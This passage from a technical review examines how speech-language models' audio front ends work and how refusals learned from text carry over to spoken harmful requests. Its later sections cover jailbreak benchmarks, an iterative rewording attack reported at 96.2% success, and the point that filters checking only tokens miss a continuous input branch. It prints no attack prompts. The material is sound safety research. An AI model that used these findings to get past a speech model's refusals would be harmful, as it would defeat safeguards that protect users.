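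This second target is a problem for the child asking about tablets, because the model learns to respond as the text model would to the written question, which is the same whoever asks it. The spare outputs could carry the child's age, but training discourages the backbone's answer from depending on it. Held and colleagues assume that audio and text should get similar responses for most inputs, which is reasonable for general questions, but a question about a dose is an exception.

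Kimi-Audio combines continuous features with quantized tokens. One branch produces GLM-4-Voice tokens at 12.5 Hz. The other takes Whisper's 50 vectors per second and reduces them to 12.5. The model looks up an embedding for each token and adds the continuous vector to it:

x_t = E(q_t) + w_t

Here q_t is the token, E its embedding and w_t the continuous vector. The backbone receives only the sum, but training can make the two branches use different directions in the same space. The continuous branch bypasses the quantizer, so the tokens' low bitrate doesn't limit what the backbone can learn about the voice. It also means that a filter that checks only the tokens would miss whatever the continuous branch carries.

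GLM-4-Voice uses the same tokens as Kimi-Audio but has no continuous branch, so the two can be roughly compared. The Kimi-Audio report includes results on MMAU, a test of questions about audio. Kimi-Audio scores 73.3% for environmental sounds and 60.7% for speech, while GLM-4-Voice scores 43.5% and 32.4%. The continuous branch probably helps, but the models' backbones and training data also differ.

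The same encoder can feed a discrete or a continuous system. *LongCat-Next* (2026), for example, places an eight-stage residual quantizer after a Whisper encoder. The label "discrete" can also be incomplete. Aloufi and colleagues apply it to Kimi-Audio, although that model's backbone also receives continuous features.

### Capacity is not information

The input to a continuous model looks enormous beside a stream of tokens. As *Competitive Audio-Language Models with Data-Efficient Single-Stage Training on Public Data* (2025) describes, Qwen2-Audio's pooling layer leaves 25 vectors per second. Each vector that enters the backbone has 4,096 numbers, and each number typically takes 16 bits:

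25 × 4,096 × 16 = 1,638,400 bits per second

That is about 1.6 Mbit/s, roughly 370 times Mimi's maximum rate and more than 9,000 times the rate of GLM-4-Voice's tokens. But the source recording is much smaller.

| Stage | Numbers per second | Bits per second at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform at 16,000 samples per second | 16,000 | 256,000 |
| Log-mel spectrogram, 128 bands | 12,800 | 204,800 |
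| Whisper large-v3 output | 64,000 | 1,024,000 |
| The same after pooling to 25 Hz | 32,000 | 512,000 |
| Input to Qwen2-Audio's backbone | 102,400 | 1,638,400 |

The capacity in the last row is more than six times that of the waveform. The projector triples the width of each vector, but by the data-processing inequality neither it nor the encoder can add information about the speaker, so most of that capacity must be redundant.

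Even the nominal bitrate depends on arbitrary choices such as numerical precision. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Discrete Speech Tokens for Semantic-Related Tasks*, count 32 bits for each number in HuBERT's features, which gives 819,200 bits per second. Using 16 bits would halve that and probably change the model's answers very little. Their clustered tokens need 650 bits per second, a reduction of 99.9%. Models that used these tokens lost some accuracy, but proportionally far less.

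A token bitrate is also an upper limit, but a much lower one. A tokenizer running at 175 bits per second has to discard most of the acoustic detail. The 1.6 Mbit/s format doesn't require discarding any, so what the vectors contain depends on the spectrogram, the encoder's training and the pooling. Only experiments can show how much of that information the backbone uses.

### Discrete and continuous input compared

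It is hard to isolate the effect of quantization by comparing finished models, because they differ in too many other ways. Wang, Li and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025). They took last-layer vectors from HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large and prepared each set in two ways.

For the discrete version, they clustered the vectors into 2,000 units, merged runs of identical units, and combined frequent sequences into a vocabulary of 6,000 tokens. For the continuous version, they joined neighbouring vectors in pairs and passed them through one linear layer. They then trained two backbones on six tasks, adjusting all the weights of Qwen1.5-0.5B and a small set of added weights in Llama 3.1-8B. The results for WavLM are typical:

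| Task | Qwen, discrete | Qwen, continuous | Llama, discrete | Llama, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, clean audiobooks | 4.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Word error rate, harder audiobooks | 10.5% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Word error rate, noisy places (CHiME-4) | 12.9% | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| Phoneme error rate | 9.6% | 12.6% | 7.0% | 10.4% |
| Intent of a command identified | 60.0% | 81.4% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
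| Emotion identified | 38.0% | 59.5% | 36.1% | 65.9% |

Continuous features outperformed discrete tokens in nearly every comparison. Discrete tokens were better at identifying phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, probably because the clusters match these sounds well. They also did slightly better in a few other cases, such as clean audiobooks with HuBERT and the smaller backbone, and they needed only 21 to 27% of the training time that continuous features did.

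With WavLM, the larger backbone improved emotion recognition by six points, but only for continuous features. Accuracy from discrete tokens stayed below 40% with both backbones. The loss of emotional information seems to come from this particular tokenization method rather than from quantization in general, since WavLM tokens with six codebooks matched continuous features on emotion in the benchmark by Mousavi and colleagues. The tokens here come from a single codebook, and merging repeated units removes much of the evidence about how long each sound lasted. The choice of layer also matters for continuous features. With HuBERT, emotion recognition worked best from layers 4 to 6, much earlier than the final layer used in the main experiment.

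Continuous features also handle noise better than discrete ones. In the clearest test, which used HuBERT and the smaller backbone, the discrete and continuous versions were trained only on audiobooks. On clean audiobooks their word error rates were similar, at 4.6% for discrete input and 4.9% for continuous. On CHiME-4, which contains speech recorded against various noisy backgrounds, the rates were 20.4% for discrete and 10.8% for continuous. Training on CHiME-4 narrowed the gap. The paper gives two figures for the discrete version after that training, 13.4% and 16.8%, but both are well above the 8.6% for continuous features.

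Noise may push a vector across the boundary between two clusters, and the backbone then receives a token for a different sound. A continuous vector shifts a little and may still be close enough to be useful. The backbone is also partly responsible for the discrete version's weakness. After Wang and colleagues trained that version to transcribe the SLURP collection of spoken commands, its accuracy at identifying intent rose from 57.0% to 66.4%. The tokens had not changed, so they already contained information that the backbone had not learned to use.

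The study did not test refusals, and it used neither Whisper features nor tokens from neural codecs or transcription-trained tokenizers.

### Do richer features expose more to attack?

Luo and colleagues say that continuous features keep more cues than tokens but expose more to attack, and Aloufi and colleagues make a similar claim. Neither paper tests it. Luo and colleagues make the claim in a survey. Aloufi and colleagues cite another survey for it, and both models in their experiments, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, use continuous features, so the experiments don't compare continuous features with tokens.

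Some parts of the claim are better supported than others. Continuous features preserve more cues than a single stream of clustered tokens, as the emotion results show, but the difference can shrink or disappear with several codebooks. If the backbone uses the extra cues, attackers can exploit them, but safety training can also make use of them.

Resistance to small, deliberate changes is a separate matter. A quantizer gives some protection because it ignores any shift that leaves a vector nearest to the same codebook entry. If c is the nearest entry to z and c′ is a rival, the distance from z to the boundary between them is

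(‖z − c′‖² − ‖z − c‖²) / (2‖c − c′‖)

In the earlier worked example of residual quantization, z was (2.7, 1.2). The first token stays the same for any shift shorter than 1.06. The second token can change after a shift of only 0.2, because its codebook stores finer corrections. Each further codebook preserves more detail, and its token usually changes with smaller shifts, so a codec with many codebooks loses much of the protection that a coarse tokenizer has.

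Zhang and colleagues point out that discrete tokenizers also compute continuous vectors before they quantize, so a disturbance to those vectors can affect both discrete and continuous designs. The quantizer removes a change that doesn't cross a boundary between tokens, but a change that does cross one gives the backbone a different token. The noise results are consistent with this and are evidence against the idea that tokens are generally more robust. They do not settle whether tokens are more robust to attacks, because an attacker searches for the worst possible change, and everyday noise isn't chosen that way.

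A fair test would apply the same safety training to the same encoder and backbone, with and without a quantizer, and then run adaptive attacks on both versions. Wang and colleagues have shown that the first step is practical. Until someone also runs the attacks, the trade-off between richness and exposure remains a plausible hypothesis.

### What developers disclose

Several companies have published details of their speech models' front ends. *Voxtral* (2025), from Mistral, specifies an encoder based on Whisper large-v3 that produces 50 vectors per second, and an adapter that reduces their number. Alibaba gives the size, frame rate and training mixture of Qwen3-Omni's encoder. Moonshot AI describes both branches of Kimi-Audio and explains how it serves the model in its Kimi app, though the app may have changed since the April 2025 report.

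Much less is known about the systems from OpenAI and Google. Goel and colleagues list the models, data and code for GPT-4o Audio, Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 as closed. Aloufi and colleagues leave OpenAI's entry blank in their table classifying models as discrete or continuous. Neither paper covers the two companies' newer voice models. Even open developers often say little about training. Chen and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-Omni as their example partly because the reports on many similar models give few details.

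A researcher can train a small network on the output of an open model's projector and check whether it can tell a child's voice from an adult's. If the model is closed, the researcher can only play the same question in both voices and compare the answers. Identical answers could mean that the front end dropped the information about the child's age, or that the backbone received it but didn't use it.

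## Frame rate

The frame rate sets how many positions each second of speech takes up in the backbone's input, whether the front end is discrete or continuous. Whisper's encoder and HuBERT both produce 50 vectors per second, and most speech models reduce that number before the input reaches the backbone, mainly to save computation. The backbone's attention layers compare each position with all earlier ones, so halving the number of positions cuts the comparisons to about a quarter. A lower rate may also improve or worsen refusals.

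### How front ends lower the rate

The usual tool is a strided convolution, like the one that halves the rate inside Whisper's encoder. Its stride s is the number of input vectors it moves forward each time:

y_t = Σ_j W_j x_{st+j}

A layer with a stride of 2 reduces 50 vectors per second to 25, and a second such layer reduces them to 12.5. Training sets the matrices W_j, so the layer can learn which parts of the sound to keep. Average pooling is the special case with equal, fixed weights. It loses the order of the vectors it averages, because swapping two of them leaves the average unchanged.

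Grouping joins neighbouring vectors end to end into one longer vector, which keeps their order. Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026) chose it over averaging for this reason in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*. The longer vector still has to pass through a quantizer or projector, which may discard some of its information.

These methods give a second of silence as many positions as a second of fast speech. Variable-rate methods use fewer positions where the sound changes little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FlexiSLM*, describe a speech model whose front end computes the cosine similarity of neighbouring vectors:

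s_t = (x_t · x_{t+1}) / (‖x_t‖ ‖x_{t+1}‖)

If s_t exceeds a threshold, the two vectors join the same group, and the front end replaces each group with its average. A small transformer then adjusts the averages using the original vectors. Removing this transformer raised the word error rate on clean audiobooks from 2.92% to 6.45%. The front end sets the threshold for each recording to reach a chosen average frame rate.

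Other variable-rate designs differ mainly in how they place the boundaries and record each token's duration. *Say More with Less* (2025) stores the duration in the token's codebook number, and *Beyond Fixed Frames* (2026) aligns tokens with written characters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?*, train a projector to produce exactly as many vectors as the transcript has text tokens. When the model is in use, it has no transcript, so a small network estimates the number of text tokens from the speech.

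Merging frames by linguistic unit does not always reduce word errors. *Interpreting and Evaluating Dynamic-Rate Speech Codec Boundaries* (2026) reports that at about 8 Hz, merging by phoneme gave a word error rate of 7.10%, against 6.47% for equal-length groups. At about 4.5 Hz, merging by syllable lowered the error rate from 17.61% to 13.85%, but placing boundaries by sound alone lowered it to 11.28%. Variable frame rates may also help preserve words more than voices. In *RubatoCodec* (2026), an adaptive codec at 6.25 Hz beat its fixed-rate counterpart on every measure except speaker similarity.

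### Rates in current models

| Model | Input positions per second | Positions for ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni | 25 | 250 |
| GLM-4-Voice, Freeze-Omni, Kimi-Audio, Qwen3-Omni, Moshi | 12.5 | 125 |
| MiMo-Audio | 6.25 | about 63 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 5 | 50 |
| FlexiSLM (2026) | adjustable, 4 to 12.5 | 40 to 125 |

Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio and Alibaba's Fun-Audio-Chat both start from 25 frames per second. MiMo-Audio groups the frames in fours, which gives 6.25 groups per second, and Fun-Audio-Chat groups them in fives, which gives 5. The speech synthesiser *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) uses a tokenizer that produces 12.5 frames per second.

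Published frame rates can refer to different points in the system. Li and colleagues list Qwen2-Audio at 25 Hz in one comparison and 50 Hz in another, probably because the second figure counts vectors before pooling. Some models also use different rates for audio input and output. Qwen2.5-Omni takes in 25 positions per second and produces 50.

### Ten seconds of speech

Suppose the child's hesitant question about the tablets lasts ten seconds. It contains a "t" with a 30-millisecond burst and ends in a 300-millisecond pitch rise. In the background, a smoke alarm with a low battery chirps once for 100 milliseconds. The table shows how many frames each sound fills.

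| Frame rate | Length of a frame | Positions | Burst of "t" | Pitch rise | Chirp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 20 ms | 500 | 1.5 | 15 | 5 |
| 25 Hz | 40 ms | 250 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 12.5 Hz | 80 ms | 125 | 0.38 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 7.5 Hz | 133 ms | 75 | 0.23 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

At 50 Hz, each sound lasts at least one frame. At 12.5 Hz, the burst shares a frame with neighbouring sounds, and if the encoder simply averages each frame, the burst makes up at most three eighths of the average. The pitch rise still covers nearly four frames, enough to appear as a series of rising values. At 7.5 Hz, the pitch rise covers little more than two frames, and the chirp is now shorter than one frame, so it blends with any speech around it.

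These figures overstate the loss in a real system. Each Whisper vector depends on the whole 30-second window, so vectors near the burst can contain some information about it. A single frame can also represent "pitch rising" directly if the front end is trained to keep that information.

### Slow frames and lossy frames

A frame's capacity depends on its number of bits as well as its length. Mimi has a lower frame rate than Spirit LM's HuBERT units but can carry far more detail. A Mimi frame lasts 80 milliseconds and can carry 352 bits when all 32 codebooks are in use, while a frame of the HuBERT units lasts 40 milliseconds and carries 9 bits.

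The tokenizer tests in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* illustrate the difference. On English recordings from Common Voice, a 25 Hz tokenizer with 6,561 codebook entries had a word error rate of 13.07%. A 12.5 Hz tokenizer with the same number of entries had a rate of 15.40%, and tripling the entries lowered it to 13.39%. Tripling a codebook adds only about 1.6 bits per frame, so the larger 12.5 Hz tokenizer nearly matched the 25 Hz one at little more than half the bitrate. The two 12.5 Hz tokenizers are easier to compare with each other than with the 25 Hz one, which came from another system, CosyVoice3. Differences in training may explain part of the gap between 13.07% and 15.40%.

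Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, separated frame rate from bitrate more thoroughly. They quantized Whisper features at eight rates from 50 to 2.08 Hz and held the total at 600 bits per second:

bits per frame = 600 / frame rate

Each frame carried 12 bits at 50 Hz, 48 at 12.5 Hz and 288 at 2.08 Hz, which kept the bitrate at about 600 bits per second. The backbone, Qwen3-4B, stayed frozen. The word error rate on clean audiobooks stayed between 2.39% and 3.90% across these rates and was lowest from 12.5 to 4.17 Hz. When every rate used a single codebook of 4,096 entries, or 12 bits per frame, errors rose steeply below 12.5 Hz. Most of the accuracy loss usually blamed on low frame rates therefore seems to come from giving each frame too few bits.

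### Experiments that vary the rate

Three other experiments changed the rate without fixing the bitrate, and all three measured word errors on the same clean audiobooks.

| Frame rate | Transcription-trained tokenizer, 1 codebook | DAC codec, 12 codebooks | FlexiSLM, continuous vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | not tested | 5.4% | not tested |
| 25 Hz | not tested | 5.8% | not tested |
| 12.5 Hz | 3.5% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
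| 6.25 Hz | 6.6% | 15.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 Hz | 8.5% | not tested | 3.3% |
| 4 Hz | not tested | not tested | 4.5% |

The first column comes from *Impact of Frame Rates on Speech Tokenizer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which also tested Mandarin. The Mandarin error rate rose from 6.85% at 12.5 Hz to 27.20% at 5 Hz, although the training data held twice as much Mandarin as English. A Mandarin syllable's tone, or pitch, helps determine which word it is. The researchers suggest that long frames can separate the tone from the syllable's consonants and vowel.

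They also moved the frame boundaries by adding up to 0.4 seconds of silence before a recording. At 5 Hz, a Mandarin sentence came out correctly when the silence lasted about 0.13 or 0.33 seconds, which are one frame apart. The English sentence "Tomorrow is the examination" came out correctly at only one of 41 settings, and one of the wrong versions was "Tomorrow I will seek some medicine". They tested only one sentence in each language, but the results show that the words reaching the backbone can depend on when a speaker starts.

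Gichamba and Busogi (2026), in *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs*, retrained DAC at different frame rates. At first, the word error rate rose from 10.6% at 12.5 Hz to 107.4% at 6.25 Hz. They traced this increase to the training clips, which lasted 0.38 seconds and so held only two frames at 6.25 Hz, whereas earlier researchers had attributed such collapses to frames that contain several phonemes. Training on longer clips with 19 frames cut the error rate at 6.25 Hz to 15.4%, although each frame still covered 2.6 phonemes on average. Similarity to the original voice fell from 0.93 at 50 Hz to 0.82 at 12.5 Hz and 0.62 at 6.25 Hz. The bitrate fell in proportion to the frame rate, so this experiment cannot show which of the two reduced the similarity.

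FlexiSLM gives a different picture of the voice. Li and colleagues ran the same trained model at several input rates:

| Task | 12.5 Hz | 6.25 Hz | 4 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in acted speech (CREMA-D) | 49% | 47% | 48% |
| Emotion in television dialogue (MELD) | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Accent (Common Voice) | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| Speaker's gender (VCTK) | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Vocal sounds such as laughter (VocalSound) | 91% | 91% | 88.5% |

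Word errors more than doubled between 12.5 and 4 Hz, but these scores barely changed. An accent or emotion is usually audible throughout a recording, so a few frames are enough to recognise it. The tests do not include brief cues partly masked by other sound, such as the chirp behind the child's question. The model had also trained on the same kinds of task, so a backbone without that training might make less use of the cues.

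### Arguments about safety

A lower frame rate produces fewer positions but does not give an attacker fewer places to interfere, because the attacker changes the waveform, and ten seconds at 16,000 samples per second contain 160,000 samples at any frame rate. Averaging four vectors halves the typical size of noise that is independent across them, but if an attacker pushes all four the same distance in the same direction, the average moves that distance too. Variable-rate front ends also use a similarity threshold to decide which frames to merge, so a small change in similarity can alter where a frame begins. Design choices unrelated to the rate matter too. Van Niekerk and colleagues attribute their tokenizer's stability under small amounts of noise to removing speaker information before clustering.

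A backbone that learned to refuse from text might recognise a harmful spoken request more reliably if the spoken version were about as long as the written one. Ye and colleagues report that English audiobooks average about 3.3 text tokens per second, so ten seconds of speech correspond to roughly 33 text tokens but 500 positions at 50 Hz. In their experiment, spoken question answering worked best at 4.17 and 6.25 Hz, and scores differed by up to a factor of four between rates with the same bitrate. When they stretched the embeddings of written questions, the backbone tolerated lengths from 0.8 to 2.2 times the original. That range includes 4.17 Hz, which is about 1.3 times the text rate, but not 12.5 Hz, which is nearly four times.

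The evidence for this argument comes from ordinary questions, not harmful ones, and the model had to speak its answers, which becomes harder at very low frame rates. The benefit may be specific to frozen backbones. FlexiSLM's backbone was instead trained on speech at many rates, and its average score for written answers to spoken questions fell from 72.4 at 12.5 Hz to 67.2 at 4 Hz. Closer resemblance to text does not ensure better performance either, since Kim and colleagues found that one version of their model had speech vectors closer to text than the final version's but performed worse on all four main benchmarks.

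Low frame rates may lose cues that matter for safety. FlexiSLM's results suggest this is less likely for cues that last through a recording. The concern remains for brief sounds and single words, especially in tonal languages and when each frame has few bits. Zeng and colleagues kept GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer at 12.5 Hz because, at 6.25 Hz, the loss of speech information outweighed the gain in accuracy from shorter sequences.

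### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have varied the frame rate alone and then measured refusals under attack. The closest is FlexiSLM, which Li and colleagues tested with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, given as speech, with GPT-5.5 scoring the answers out of 5. Written answers scored 5.00 at 12.5 Hz and 4.97 at 4 Hz, so the model evidently does not need many frames to refuse a plainly worded request. But a difference would be hard to detect with scores this close to the maximum, and nobody tried to get around the refusals. The training prompts also came partly from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. FlexiSLM had therefore probably been trained to refuse spoken requests, so its results are weak evidence about refusals learned only from text.

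Comparing released models would not fill the gap because, as with quantization, they differ in too many other ways, including safety training and bits per frame. On the same requests, Kimi-Audio scored 4.98 and GLM-4-Voice 4.74, although both run at 12.5 Hz. That difference is eight times the one between FlexiSLM's fastest and slowest settings. Newer models also tend to have lower frame rates (Qwen2.5-Omni runs at 25 Hz and its successor, Qwen3-Omni, at 12.5 Hz), so an apparent benefit of slow frames could reflect better safety training in later models.

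A controlled test could start from Ye and colleagues' set-up, which keeps the backbone frozen and the bitrate constant. Researchers would need to play harmful and harmless requests at each frame rate and design a separate adaptive attack for each version. Repeating the test with constant bits per frame would show whether any change in refusals came from frame length or from the information each frame carries.

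## How refusals learned from text carry over to speech

The simplest test of whether refusals carry over is to give a model the same harmful request in writing and in speech and compare the answers. In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues did this with twelve models. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of the written requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones, but the gap varied widely between models.

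### Twelve models, two forms of each request

The 246 requests average about 12 words. Google's speech synthesiser read them in a neutral voice with an American accent. Some models cannot run without audio, so for the written test they received the typed request with one second of silence. Every model gave its most probable answer, which removes random variation between runs.

GPT-4o scored the answers out of 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as harmful. To check these scores, graduate students labelled 180 answers. They disagreed with GPT-4o on three, which they labelled safe and GPT-4o had scored as harmful. Six volunteers also recorded the requests, and the average success rate for their voices was close to the rate for the synthetic voice.

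The last column of the table shows how well each model did on a separate quiz of 455 spoken multiple-choice questions with four options.

| Model | Input | Backbone | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, speech | Spoken quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | tokens | LLaMA | 29.8% | 20.7% | 3.3% |
| Spirit LM | tokens | Llama 2 7B | 56.1% | 27.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-4-Voice | tokens | GLM-4-9B-Base | 18.7% | 19.5% or 26.4% | 52.5% |
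| SALMONN | continuous | Vicuna 13B | 38.2% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | continuous | Qwen 7B | 6.9% | 7.3% | 44.2% |
| LLaMA-Omni | continuous | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.6% | 58.9% | 27.3% |
| DiVA | continuous | Llama 3 8B | 5.3% | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Freeze-Omni | continuous | Qwen2 7B Instruct | 9.8% | 13.0% | 30.8% |
| VITA-1.0 | continuous | Mixtral 8x7B | 12.6% | 41.5% | 29.9% |
| VITA-1.5 | continuous | Qwen2 7B Instruct | 12.6% | 14.6% | 71.2% |
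| GPT-4o Audio | undisclosed | undisclosed | 0.8% | 3.3% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | undisclosed | undisclosed | 4.1% | 5.7% | 87.0% |

Refusals carry over to plainly spoken requests in most of these models. In eight of them, the rates of harmful answers to text and speech differ by no more than about three points, if we take the lower figure for GLM-4-Voice. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, since a rate near 20% measured on 246 requests has a margin of error of about five points either way. The higher average for speech comes from LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, whose rates rose by 49 and 29 points. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave fewer harmful answers to speech than to text.

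### Hidden states in three models

To find out why models differ, Peng and colleagues recorded the state of the backbone's last layer in LLaMA-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice. They did this for harmful requests, persuasive rewordings of them, and harmless requests, each in both text and speech. GPT-4o had made the harmless requests by rewriting the harmful ones; for example, a tutorial on making a bomb became one on making a papier-mâché volcano. They plotted the states with t-SNE, a method that maps long vectors to points in two dimensions so that similar ones are close together.

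In LLaMA-Omni, the written requests formed separate clusters by type, but the spoken ones formed a single cluster. In Qwen2-Audio, both written and spoken requests were separated by type. In GLM-4-Voice, the written and spoken requests overlapped. The researchers concluded that discrete tokens preserve text safety when combined with interleaved training, in which speech and text alternate within one sequence. They expect continuous encoders to fail to preserve it unless training corrects the mismatch between speech and text.

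The plots are consistent with the success rates but may not add independent evidence. The last layer comes just before the output, so its state partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. If the model is about to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, that alone could make them form a single cluster.

The success rate counts answers that score 4 or 5, which must contain prohibited content related to the request. LLaMA-Omni gave such answers to 58.9% of the spoken requests. In those cases, the front end must have passed the words to the backbone, which did not refuse them, although it refuses the same words in writing.

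### Do discrete tokens deserve the credit?

Qwen2-Audio is the clearest counterexample to the claim about tokens. It uses continuous features, its two rates differ by 0.4 points, and both are far below GLM-4-Voice's.

The encoder can't explain these differences either. Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and DiVA all use Whisper large-v3, yet their attack success rates for speech are 7.3%, 58.9% and 7.7%. LLaMA-Omni and DiVA also have closely related backbones, but they differ in their projectors and training. LLaMA-Omni joins neighbouring Whisper vectors and maps them with a linear layer. DiVA learns to respond to speech as it would to the transcript. This was a weakness for the child's question, but it helps here because it practically makes the transfer of refusals a training goal.

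From text to speech, the average success rate falls from 34.9% to 22.5% for the three models with token input and rises from 13.6% to 25.9% for the seven with continuous input. Even so, four of the continuous models have a lower rate for speech than any token model. The fall among token models comes entirely from SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, and there are three reasons not to attribute it to their tokenizers.

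These two models scored 3.3% and 9.7% on the spoken quiz, where guessing would score about 25%, so they must often have failed to choose any option. They probably could not follow many of the harmful requests either. But the quiz is an imperfect measure of comprehension, because it also requires answers in a particular form. SALMONN scored only 2.6%, yet it gave harmful answers equally often to written and spoken requests, so it evidently understood many of them.

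Spirit LM is built on the base version of Llama 2, which Meta had not yet trained to chat or refuse. The finished model gave harmful answers to 56.1% of written requests, so there was little refusal behavior to carry over to speech. GLM-4-Voice also started from a base model, so most of its refusals must come from later training. Its rates of harmful answers are similar for text and speech, which may be because this later training covered both, rather than because refusals carried over from text.

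Spirit LM's training also interleaves speech with text, yet its two rates differ by 29 points, so interleaving alone is not enough to make them match. The models also differ in their training tasks and in the amount and kind of speech data, which is the usual problem with comparing finished models.

Models also seem to have trouble understanding translated requests. The average success rate was 22.1% in English and between 6.5% and 18.9% in nine other languages, probably because most of the models had little training in them. Qwen2-Audio's rate instead rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese and 25.2% in Korean, so it understood enough to comply but refused less reliably. Peng and colleagues did not report results for written requests in those languages, so the weakness could come from the language rather than from speech.

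### Two figures for GLM-4-Voice

The case for discrete tokens relies heavily on GLM-4-Voice, but JALMBench gives two success rates for it on the same 246 spoken requests. The rate is 19.5% (48 requests) in the detailed results and the discussion of architecture, and 26.4% (65 requests) in the comparisons of voices and languages and as the baseline for the changes under audio attacks. The appendix doesn't explain the difference, and random sampling can't account for it because the models always gave their most probable answer.

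The higher figure, 26.4%, looks more typical of the model. On nine other sets of English recordings, including different accents, synthesisers and human speakers, the model's rate was between 24.8% and 32.5%. If 26.4% is right, the gap between text and speech is 7.7 points instead of 0.8. That is larger than the gap for any continuous model except LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, and the average for all twelve models rises to 22.1%.

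### The 96.2% attack

AdvWave has the highest attack success rate in JALMBench, 96.2%. JALMBench lists it among the attacks that originate in audio, and one version of AdvWave does alter the waveform. But in the version that reached 96.2%, another language model rewrites the request over as many as 30 rounds, and a synthesiser then reads the result aloud. Because the search changes only the words, its success is little evidence about encoders. It mostly shows that wording which defeats a backbone's refusals can also reach the backbone through speech.

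### The "alignment curse"

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Their argument concerns the backbone's internal state z in a middle or late layer. A set of written requests produces one distribution of states, P_text, and the same requests read aloud produce another, P_audio. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two are:

KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) = average of ln [P_audio(z) / P_text(z)], with z drawn from P_audio

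It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The theorem states that if the divergence is at most d, then

|unsafe rate in speech − unsafe rate in text| ≤ √(d/2)

The proof uses f(z), the probability that the backbone goes on to give an unsafe answer from state z. The same layers process z whether it came from speech or text, so f is the same function in both cases, and each unsafe rate is the average of f over the corresponding distribution of states. Because f lies between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

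Suppose the divergence d is 0.08. Then √(0.08/2) = 0.2, so the two rates differ by at most 20 percentage points. If a model answers 5% of written requests unsafely, it answers at most 25% of spoken requests unsafely. If a text attack succeeds 80% of the time, its spoken version succeeds at least 60% of the time. Guaranteeing a difference of at most five points would require d to be 0.005 or less.

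At d = 2 the bound reaches 1, or 100 percentage points. Any two rates differ by at most that much, so the theorem is uninformative when d is 2 or more. Speech and text may still get the same answers when the divergence is above 2, but this argument cannot rule out different ones.

The theorem also assumes that z contains everything the later layers use. If z is only the vector at the last input position, as in the paper's plots, it determines the first token of the answer. Later tokens also depend on the states at earlier positions, which may differ more between speech and text than z does.

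### What the measurements show

To estimate the divergence, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell states produced by speech from states produced by text. The better the classifier separates them, the larger the estimate. They used 100 harmful requests and three automated methods of rewording them, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing the harmful content was. The table compares the results for two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and InteractiveOmni. The bound applies to an average of these scores much as it does to a rate.

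| Model | Type of rewording | Divergence | Largest gap allowed | Score, text | Score, speech | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | persuasion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | strategy search | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | formatted text | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni | persuasion | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
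| InteractiveOmni | strategy search | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni | formatted text | 3.37 | no limit | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Where the bound sets a limit, the actual gap stays within it. Text attacks also lost much more of their effectiveness in speech on InteractiveOmni, where every divergence was above 3. Chen and colleagues suggest that the formatted requests transferred poorly because a synthesiser drops or mangles the punctuation and line breaks they rely on.

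The divergence still predicts the gap poorly. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it was 15 times larger for formatted text than for strategy search, but the two gaps were nearly equal.

The small divergence estimates may also be too low. Before training the classifier, the researchers compressed each state to 15 numbers to keep the estimates stable. Compression can lower the divergence between two distributions but never raise it, by the same data-processing principle that limits a front end. A simple classifier may then miss some of the remaining difference. The true divergence for persuasive requests could therefore be well above 0.02, and the theorem's guarantee for them correspondingly weaker.

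In layer-by-layer measurements of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the representations of speech and text were far apart in the backbone's early layers and converged in the middle and late ones. The backbone can bring the two together, so the audio front end doesn't have to produce vectors that resemble text.

Between 92% and 96% of InteractiveOmni's answers to the spoken attacks contained no recognised refusal phrase, so its lower scores for speech don't mean that it was safer. Its answers were less useful to an attacker, perhaps because it could not follow long and unusual spoken requests, and a better front end might remove that protection.

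### Refusals and weaknesses travel together

The theorem applies to safe behaviour as well as unsafe behaviour. If the unsafe rate for text is at most ε, the unsafe rate for speech is at most ε + √(d/2). So if a developer makes the backbone treat speech like text, both its refusals and the gaps in them should carry over.

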